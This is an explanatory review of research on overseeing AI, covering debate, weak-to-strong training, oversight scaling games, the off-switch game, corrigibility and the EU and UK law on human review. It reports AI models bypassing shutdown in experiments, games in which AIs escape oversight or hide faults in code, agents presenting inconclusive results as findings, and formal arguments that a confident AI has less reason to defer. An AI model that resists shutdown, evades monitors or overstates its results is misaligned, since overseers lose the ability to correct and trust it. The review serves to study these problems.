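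Early experiments suggest that debate is most useful when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In its review of this research, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports that debate helped when debaters could consult a text hidden from the judge, but otherwise did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debaters can quote a hidden text as evidence for the judge to weigh, but they may have nothing comparable to offer when their only advantage is a better understanding of the subject.

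Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each had one true and one false answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both in three short turns. Participants chose an answer before and after reading a debate.

The share of participants who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In a comparison experiment, in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer and took questions, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Part of the gain from debate may mean little, because participants started below 50%, and a debate that merely confused them into guessing would also have raised their accuracy. They finished 7.6 points above chance, which could be luck with about 100 people in each experiment. The evidence is stronger when combined with a second experiment,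 in which people read debates before discussing them in groups. Across the two, 61.3% were right after the debate.

People who felt sure of themselves after the debate were right more often, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for the confident ones, gave 65.3% accuracy. Talking it over did not improve accuracy further. A developer could therefore do better by asking several people separately and discarding the hesitant answers than by relying on one judge. Even the best of these results, however, leaves about a quarter of the judgements wrong.

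Debate helped AI judges less reliably. When given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that replaces its human judges with AI ones can't assume that debate will still help.

Debaters can also win without being right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates between two AIs about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated appeals to an early piece of information. The two sides named the true culprit equally often, but the trick shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).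 The researchers could not show an effect for any single trick.

The experiment probably overstates the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or objected to the jargon, even though debate is meant to expose such faults. The results show that readers don't discount these tricks on their own, but we don't yet know how well a good opponent could counter them.

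### Splitting a task into parts

Task decomposition breaks a task into smaller questions that judges can answer. Someone who can't evaluate a 300-page report may be able to check each table against its source. Iterated amplification, a training method proposed in 2018, applies the same idea by combining answers to easy questions into an answer to a hard one, then using that answer to train a model.

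The parts must be small enough to check, and together they must settle the original question. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people given subtasks about a conversation's subject matter had no chance to notice that an AI was deceiving someone. Mistakes also become more likely as the number of parts grows. If an argument has 100 steps and a reviewer judges each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, the chance of judging all 100 correctly is only about 37%. If only one step is false, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a one in ten chance of finding it. Debate could make the false step easier to find if the opponent knows which one it is, but sometimes neither debater knows.

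Specialists in different fields can sometimes judge work together that none of them could judge alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy using specialists who can only rule answers out. A cardiologist may know that a patient's illness has nothing to do with the heart without knowing what it is. Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the AI is wrong, the specialist will rule out its diagnosis a third of the time. So if specialists rule out the AI's diagnosis in 4% of cases, its error rate is about 12%.

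This gives a hospital a fair estimate of the AI's error rate even though nobody there could have made every diagnosis. But it reveals only a third of the errors, so it is better suited to deciding whether to buy a tool than to protecting a particular patient. It also fails if the AI's mistakes cluster in a speciality that none of the experts covers.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

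In weak-to-strong training, a person or a weaker model labels examples as well as they can, and never judges the strong model's answers. Developers train the strong model on those labels, hoping it will outperform its teacher. This hope is reasonable if the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge and the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

Whether the strong model copies the teacher's mistakes depends partly on whether those mistakes are random or systematic. If a fifth of the labels on a set of brain scans are wrong at random, the correct rule still fits the labels better than any other simple rule, and the strong model may learn it. But if the teacher misses every faint bleed, the rule that best fits the labels is to call scans with faint bleeds healthy. A strong model that learned this rule would share the teacher's blind spot, and the teacher could not detect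 the problem by checking the model's answers.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, a project in which AI agents improved weak-to-strong training more than people had, in a limited comparison. An automatic scorer measured how well the strong model performed. That is possible in an experiment where somebody knows the right answers, but not when the model is too advanced for anyone to supply them.

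### How far a weaker overseer can reach

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind the model it oversees. They estimated each AI model's general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The votes are used to calculate each model's Elo rating, and the capability gap is the overseen model's rating minus the overseer's.

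Engels and colleagues then had the models play four games in which one side tried to escape or deceive oversight and the other tried to prevent it. Each model received two more ratings per game, one for each side. The researchers plotted these ratings against general ability to estimate how often an overseer would succeed at a given gap in ability. The table shows their estimates for a gap of 400 points.

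| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after reading two AIs' arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that another AI put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the highest, but a judge could score 50% by guessing, so all four figures suggest that a gap of this size leaves little effective oversight. Success falls further as the gap widens, though in debate it levels off near 50%.

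These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps doesn't always help. If ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and two models of equal ability have equal chances, an overseer who is 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points would each succeed 24% of the time, but both would succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead gives each overseer a 400-point advantage, a single step across the same 400-point gap succeeds 50% of the time, two steps succeed 58% of the time, and three succeed 56% of the time.

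Nesting can therefore extend oversight that already works, but it can't overcome a game that favours the opponent. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the opponent does. Debate came closest. On one set of questions, judges did better as their general ability increased, while debaters' success hardly changed with theirs.

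The numbers are rough. Every player was an AI from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers simply instructed the models to deceive or escape. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect what people like as well as what models can do. In the code game, stronger models won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. If attackers learned to hide faults better, the rates might be even lower.

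AI companies do not seem to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading company using such protocols in production. It also finds no research on how people could oversee the huge volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics offers the strongest case for overseeing work that one could not have produced. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not any person could follow it. The kernel checks every line equally strictly, however long the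 proof is, so tired reviewers and persuasive writing are no longer a problem.

Lean certifies that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that it means what its author intended. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the author has declared both to be natural numbers, because these can't be negative. A theorem that uses subtraction may therefore mean something different from the same formula in a textbook. An author might also accidentally assume that a number is both greater than 10 and less than 1. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about it.

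A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and confirm that the proof relies on no unusual axioms. This can take expertise, since the definitions behind a modern theorem may fill many pages, but it is usually far less work than following the proof, let alone finding it. The kernel checks the reasoning, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the statement was the right one to prove.

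This division of labour becomes important at the scale of OpenAI's October 2026 release. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A person still has to check the reasoning in any manuscript that has no formal proof.

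OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI also corrected 14 others within 24 hours. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the papers, a low rate for research mathematics produced so quickly, although one day is not long enough to find every error. Lean would reject a proof whose argument depended on a wrong sign, but if the wrong sign were in the theorem's statement, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong result.

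Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). After a proof passes, people still have to understand it, connect it to other results and decide whether it matters. But they can do this at their own pace, because nobody needs to understand a proof to know it is correct.

Few other tasks allow a check this strong. Engineers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but someone still has to judge whether the specification covers everything the program should do. This works for a sorting routine, which has to return the same items in order, but nobody can write a comparable specification for a correct diagnosis or a fair prison sentence.

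### When nobody has an answer key

Research in machine learning is closer to diagnosis than to mathematics in this respect. To test whether AI agents can do such research, Kirgis and colleagues approached the researchers behind two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and further computing credits for experiments. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, could use the internet but could not find the original results there. The original researchers then graded the agent's work as they would any conference submission.

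The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented inconclusive results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

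The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers is also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found almost all the same problems, so the failures were probably not specific to one model. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

The authors could judge these papers with confidence because they had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is a much weaker check. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. A laboratory that relied on such reviewers could get a poor paper accepted by submitting enough poor papers.

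Grading by the original authors is more reliable, but it takes days of an expert's time per paper. It also depends on the grader knowing more about the question than the agent does. If agents develop better research judgement than their graders, an expert may reject a good idea because they can't see why it would work, just as an amateur might veto a chess engine's sacrifice.

AI reviewers might take over some of the grading by screening out weak papers before an expert reads them. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. These reviewers raised many of the same objections as the authors and did not recommend acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. These two projects can't show whether the same reviewers would recognise a good paper, because the agents never wrote one.

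## Why a better-informed AI has less reason to defer

An overseer who can't judge an AI system's work can still switch the system off, unless the system stops them. A radiology tool can't do that, but an agent that can change its own permissions might be able to. It could also have a reason to, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, a system built to complete a task can't complete it after a shutdown.

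*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two conditions under which an AI would do better by leaving its off switch alone: the AI must be unsure what people want, and people must be good at judging its plans. An AI that learns more about people becomes less unsure what they want, and one that becomes more expert than its overseers has less to gain from their judgement.

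### The off-switch game

The game has a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action has some value to the human, which may be negative, and a shutdown is worth zero. The robot aims to benefit the human, but it knows only how likely each possible value is. In these models, saying that an AI "prefers" an option means only that the option has the highest expected value.

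Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, and Alice agrees only when she would benefit, she agrees 60% of the time and gains 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose the range is −10 to 90, which makes the assistant 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the benefit of asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

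Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A refusal from such a human can only prevent harm. But in the hotel example, the advantage of asking fell from 8 to 0.5 as the assistant became more confident, and it would be zero if the assistant were certain. The proof also assumes that asking places no burden on the human. If answering the question makes Alice worse off by more than 0.5, the confident assistant should book without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines how such burdens change the robot's best strategy.

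The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence about the action. If the robot treated a shutdown as a random event, waiting could never beat the better of its other two options.

### A human who sometimes judges wrongly

Suppose an action gains *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L*, and the human judges it correctly with probability *h* whether it is good or bad. The robot's three options have these expected values:

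- acting at once: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- switching itself off: 0
- asking: *phG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L*

Compared with acting, asking prevents a loss when the human blocks a bad action, which is worth (1 − *p*)*hL* on average. It also forfeits a gain when the human blocks a good one, which costs *p*(1 − *h*)*G*. Asking is therefore better than acting if

*h*/(1 − *h*) > *pG*/((1 − *p*)*L*).

When the stakes are equal, this condition reduces to *h* > *p*, the same comparison of accuracies that decides whether a radiologist should overrule a tool. In the table, the gain is set at 1 and the human is assumed to be right 80% of the time.

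| AI's confidence that the action is good | Loss if it is bad | Value of acting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 10 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

At 90% confidence, the AI acts without asking if the possible loss equals the possible gain. If the loss is ten times the gain, it asks the human, because a 10% chance of losing 10 outweighs a 90% chance of gaining 1. Asking must also be better than switching off, but here that only requires the human to be right more than 53% of the time. At 99.9% confidence with the same stakes, the AI acts again, and would ask only a human who was right more than 99% of the time. For it to ask a human who is right 80% of the time, the loss would have to be about 250 times the gain. Roughly, whenever the AI's doubt falls to a tenth of what it was, the loss has to be ten times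 larger relative to the gain for the AI to keep asking.

The *p* in the inequality is the AI's own estimate, which may be wrong. An AI that is mistakenly 99.9% sure stops deferring at the same point as one with good grounds for its confidence, though its overseers need the off switch far more. Designers can't solve this by programming in extra doubt. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

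Their own treatment of human error lets the action's value vary continuously. If the robot's belief about that value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the best alternative is

σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *r* measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and *c* is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess. A robot that learns more has a smaller σ², and a human who can't tell good actions from bad ones has an *r* near zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give its passenger an off switch. Few people would disagree, but a sufficiently capable AI might conclude from the same formula that it has little reason to defer to adults either.

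Even a small rate of misleading answers can stop an AI from asking. In the hotel example, the assistant that is 90% sure expects Alice to gain 45 on average if she likes the hotel and to lose 5 if she doesn't. The right-hand side of the inequality is (0.9 × 45)/(0.1 × 5), or 81, so the assistant should book without asking if more than one in 82 of her answers is misleading. This matches Neth's threshold of about 1.2%. Answers can mislead because the assistant mishears them, or because people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves.

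Neth accepts that ignoring an unreliable answer can be reasonable, but objects that whether the AI does so now depends on its starting beliefs about what people want. The off-switch game was attractive because designers who can't write down human values correctly could rely on the AI to ask. They would probably find it just as hard to write down the correct starting beliefs.

Listening to people is also different from deferring to them. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, committing to do whatever she says is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking without asking, because the assistant would book no matter what she said. An AI could therefore keep consulting people after their answers had stopped affecting its decisions.

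### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

The off-switch game has only one decision, whereas Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. The human knows what they value but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot uses the orders as evidence of what the human values. For example, a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who has switched on manual mode by accident.

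A robot that always obeys can never do better than its orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of the evidence obeys every order if and only if the human never gives a wrong one. Otherwise, it benefits the human more by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow an order only when it would have chosen the same action anyway. The less reliable the human is, the more the robot's disobedience eventually helps, although the robot also takes longer to learn from unreliable orders.

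These proofs assume that the robot's model covers everything the human cares about. Suppose the hotel assistant's model includes price and location but not noise. When Alice turns down a cheap, central hotel above a nightclub, the assistant has to attribute her refusal to a mistake or to odd tastes in price or location. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

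Milli and colleagues also devised a way for the robot to check its model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations, and counts how many of those orders make sense under at least one set of preferences it can represent. If too many don't, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This check improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. However, the humans were simulated, and their errors were simple and random. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are much better.

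### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI may bypass its human overseer even when the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal. In the paper's main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth zero, and running it has the following values:

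| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. The person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Running old code on the wrong computer does little damage, and the person now knows that the code is new whenever the AI asks. Under the best arrangement, therefore, the AI bypasses the off switch half the time.

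Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI's observations already contain everything relevant that the human has observed, there is a best arrangement in which the AI never asks. If the human has the AI's information as well as their own, there is a best arrangement in which the AI always asks. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI ask less. In a variant with three operating systems, the AI always asked when the person could see only the first digit of the version number. When the person could see the full number, the AI stopped asking about one of its two types of code, and the average value rose from 1 to 1.33.

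One remedy is for the AI to explain itself. In the first example, if the AI always asked and could tell the person which code it had, the person could approve exactly the right combinations, raising the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed, though one that can send only a few different messages may defer less than one that can send none. In their model, however, the human understands every message perfectly. A tool that detects bleeds the radiologist can't see could send every pixel of the scan, and the radiologist still wouldn't see the bleeds.

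In these examples, the AI bypasses people only when this makes them better off on average, as measured by the values in the model. Garber and colleagues argue that these values may not capture everything people want, so an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise them could do harm that the model leaves out.

### An AI that no longer needs to ask

In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable its off switch and learn from those sources before deciding what to do.

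Suppose the hotel assistant is 60% sure that Alice wants the room, and Alice judges correctly 80% of the time. If booking gains 1 when she wants the room and loses 1 when she doesn't, booking at once is worth 0.20 and asking her first is worth 0.40. But if the assistant could study her past bookings and then tell with 95% accuracy whether she wants the room, studying and deciding alone would be worth 0.55. It would then be either about 97% sure that she wants the room or about 93% sure that she doesn't, so her answer would not be reliable enough to change its decision. If it could predict her answer with certainty, asking would give it no new information.

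*updated deference*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Its argument concerns an AI that is unsure of its true goal and believes that people know more about it. The AI has a better option than shutdown, which is to learn the goal by watching people and then pursue it more effectively than they could. Accepting shutdown seems reasonable because people would then pursue the goal better without the AI, but shutdown now would prevent the AI from doing this. An AI that foresees what it will learn therefore has a reason to resist before it has learned anything.

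This would be harmless if the AI were certain to end up with the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour, which it could learn from people, but not about whether anyone wants the paperclips. If people reached for the off switch, the AI might conclude that it had picked the wrong colour. The post describes how MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised the problem as an objection to the approach of CHAI, Russell's group at Berkeley, which helped to develop the off-switch game.

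The LessWrong essay considers several ways to keep the AI unsure of its goal and finds a fault in each. If designers make the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about its goal, it has no reason to think people would pursue that goal well, and so no reason to defer to them. If human behaviour is compatible with several possible goals and serves them all fairly well, the AI can probably find something that serves them all better. If no evidence could ever settle which goal is right, the AI will act on an average of the possibilities, so one that is unsure whether to make paperclips or staples might fill half the universe with each.

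According to the essay, the AI would have to believe that its reasoning about its goal will go wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including people's attempts to switch it off. The essay offers no finished design for such a belief. Milli and colleagues' check is a modest step in this direction, since it makes a robot obey when orders don't fit its model. But the check can't detect an error that never shows up in the orders, and an AI with a flexible enough model could explain any order.

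### Making deference a goal in its own right

Designers could instead build in deference directly, so that it doesn't depend on the AI being unsure. Nate Soares and colleagues set out this aim in their 2015 paper "Corrigibility", and Thorstad (2026) lists their criteria in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

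Goals with these effects are hard to find. Soares and colleagues tried adjusting an AI's goal so that the AI would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this could at best make the AI indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Although an indifferent AI has no reason to disable the switch, it also has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks.

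Hudson (2025) shows in *Corrigibility Transformation* how simple rewards and penalties for responding to shutdown requests go wrong. In one example, an AI moves across a grid towards a target and has to cross a square that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid blocks such requests. If designers penalise the AI for refusing a request, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting, it goes back and forth over the square to trigger more requests.

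Hudson's solution lets the AI refuse shutdown without penalty, scores each action as if the AI had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the AI refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 8. Under the original goal, the AI takes the direct route and refuses. Under the new goal, with a bonus of 0.1, the direct route scores 10.1 if the AI accepts and 10 if it refuses, while the detour scores at most 8.1. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal, without making the AI less effective before the first request arrives.

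The proof holds, however, only if the AI chooses each action for its immediate score, which already includes a prediction of later results. An AI that also acted to raise future scores could still have a reason to protect its goal. Every other way of blocking a request must also leave the AI at least slightly worse off. Hudson tested the method in small grid worlds. In a further test, language models given the idea only as a prompt instruction became much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid a shutdown.

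Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify a loss on the first score. Nayebi proves that such an AI always waits for approval. Nayebi also proves that if developers train the scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation has a limit that depends on the size of the errors.

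A rule that makes the AI always ask first gives up about a fifth of the expected value in the third row of the first table, where the AI is 99.9% sure. A larger problem is that Nayebi's proof that people benefit overall assumes a vigilant human, who switches the AI off whenever its plan looks harmful given what they know. But most testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Nayebi also proves that an AI can be beneficial without being corrigible, or corrigible and still do harm on balance, so the overseer's competence limits how safe a perfectly deferential system can be.

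*The Law of Stop* (2026) cites Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, who argue that the penalty for evading shutdown must be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The veto inequality suggests why, since evading shutdown could be worth any finite penalty if the gain were large enough or the AI's doubt small enough. But shutdown must also be safe, and it might not be if the system is running a power grid. Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes an AI whose main goal is to be switched off. It would not resist shutdown, but it might misbehave to make people switch it off.

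Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button made the game longer. The trained agents used their time well but chose the length of the game more or less at random. They would choose this way even if the longer game offered a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad thinks this sacrifices too much when nobody has shown that current systems need such training.

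### Idealised agents and today's models

The theorems of Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Garber, Hudson and Nayebi hold if their assumptions do. They describe agents that have an explicit goal and choose whatever scores highest on it, and most also assume exact probabilities. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such decision rules. A coding agent asks for permission because its software stops it until somebody answers or because its developers trained it to ask, and probably not because it has compared *h* with *p*. We therefore can't use the theorems to predict how likely a current model is to resist shutdown, or whether it will defer less as it becomes more capable.

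Thornley has also proved a theorem that seems to predict resistance. Under six conditions, an agent that expects better results from continuing than from shutdown will act to prevent the shutdown. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the effect of asking the agent to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and the agent may also care about respecting people's wishes. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The point about evidence is weaker for a very well-informed AI, which would learn less from the request. Such an AI would have to care about respecting the request for the request's own sake.

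Training might produce an AI that defers anyway. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference stable. The paper itself conjectures that AI systems will usually treat their goals as settled and so have little reason to defer. It accepts that this conjecture holds only if trained deference fails to carry over to unfamiliar situations.

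Experiments offer limited evidence that AI models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

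Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether once the instructions explained how to allow it. The models also complied when told that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. An agent trying to protect its future rewards should have resisted at least as much after hearing that, so the original resistance probably came from confusion about which instruction to follow.

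## What the law counts as human involvement

An AI system that accepts correction is useful to its overseers only if someone can correct it. For some decisions, European and British law requires such a person, or gives those affected extra rights if there is none. Courts and regulators therefore need a way to distinguish a reviewer who takes part in a decision from one who only signs it.

### Decisions taken solely by a machine

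Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The National Law Review describes this as a ban with exceptions, such as when the person consents or the automated decision is necessary for a contract. A company that relies on either exception must still let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human reconsider it.

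A company could try to avoid the ban by having an employee click "approve" on every case. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2017 guidance, which *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* quotes. Under the guidance, oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement.

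This standard concerns the reviewer's role, not whether the review improves results. A radiologist who corrects five drafts and makes five others worse has the authority and competence to change drafts and uses both, so the review would probably count as human involvement even though patients gain nothing overall. The American bail judges would probably meet the standard too, although most of them did worse than the formula when they overruled it.

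Article 22 also gives companies a reason to make a human review look more substantial than it is. Its rights to contest a decision and have a human reconsider it apply only if the original decision involved no real human review. If a regulator mistakes a nominal review for a real one, the applicant has fewer rights than if the company had openly automated the decision.

### When a score is already the decision

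Article 22 assumes there is a single decision to examine. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes an English council that used machine learning to predict which older residents were at risk of falling. The system searched social care case notes for signs of risk and flagged everyone above a threshold. Call-centre staff then phoned the people on the list and offered help such as exercise classes. Members of the project team reminded one another that a human always chose the care. But one practitioner suggested that passing the list to the call centre was itself a decision, and the system had already influenced who would get a call.

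The team considered having someone read the case notes of every flagged resident, or using a spreadsheet check to remove people who had died or lived in care homes. Neither would have helped a resident whom the system wrongly rated low-risk, because nobody would have looked at that person's case.

Credit scoring can split a decision between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer who was refused credit because of a score and asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since any harm came from the lender's independent choice. The lender could not explain a score that another company had calculated.

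The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected SCHUFA's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. The court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

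The ruling comes close to a test of effective control, because it depends on how far the score determines the outcome, regardless of who signs the decision. But the rate at which a bank follows a score is an imperfect measure of the score's influence, because it doesn't show what loan officers would have decided without it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them without seeing the scores, the scores may have changed only five outcomes. If the officers would have refused 40, the scores changed at least 55.

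The court set no threshold for "strongly". A more accurate score is more likely to qualify, since lenders have more reason to follow it. A bank could try to escape the ruling by telling its staff to overturn more scores, but if the scores are more accurate than the staff, its lending decisions would usually get worse.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

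The Act also relaxed the ban, so organisations may now automate most significant decisions completely if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, the test now determines whether people get these safeguards, rather than whether the organisation may automate.

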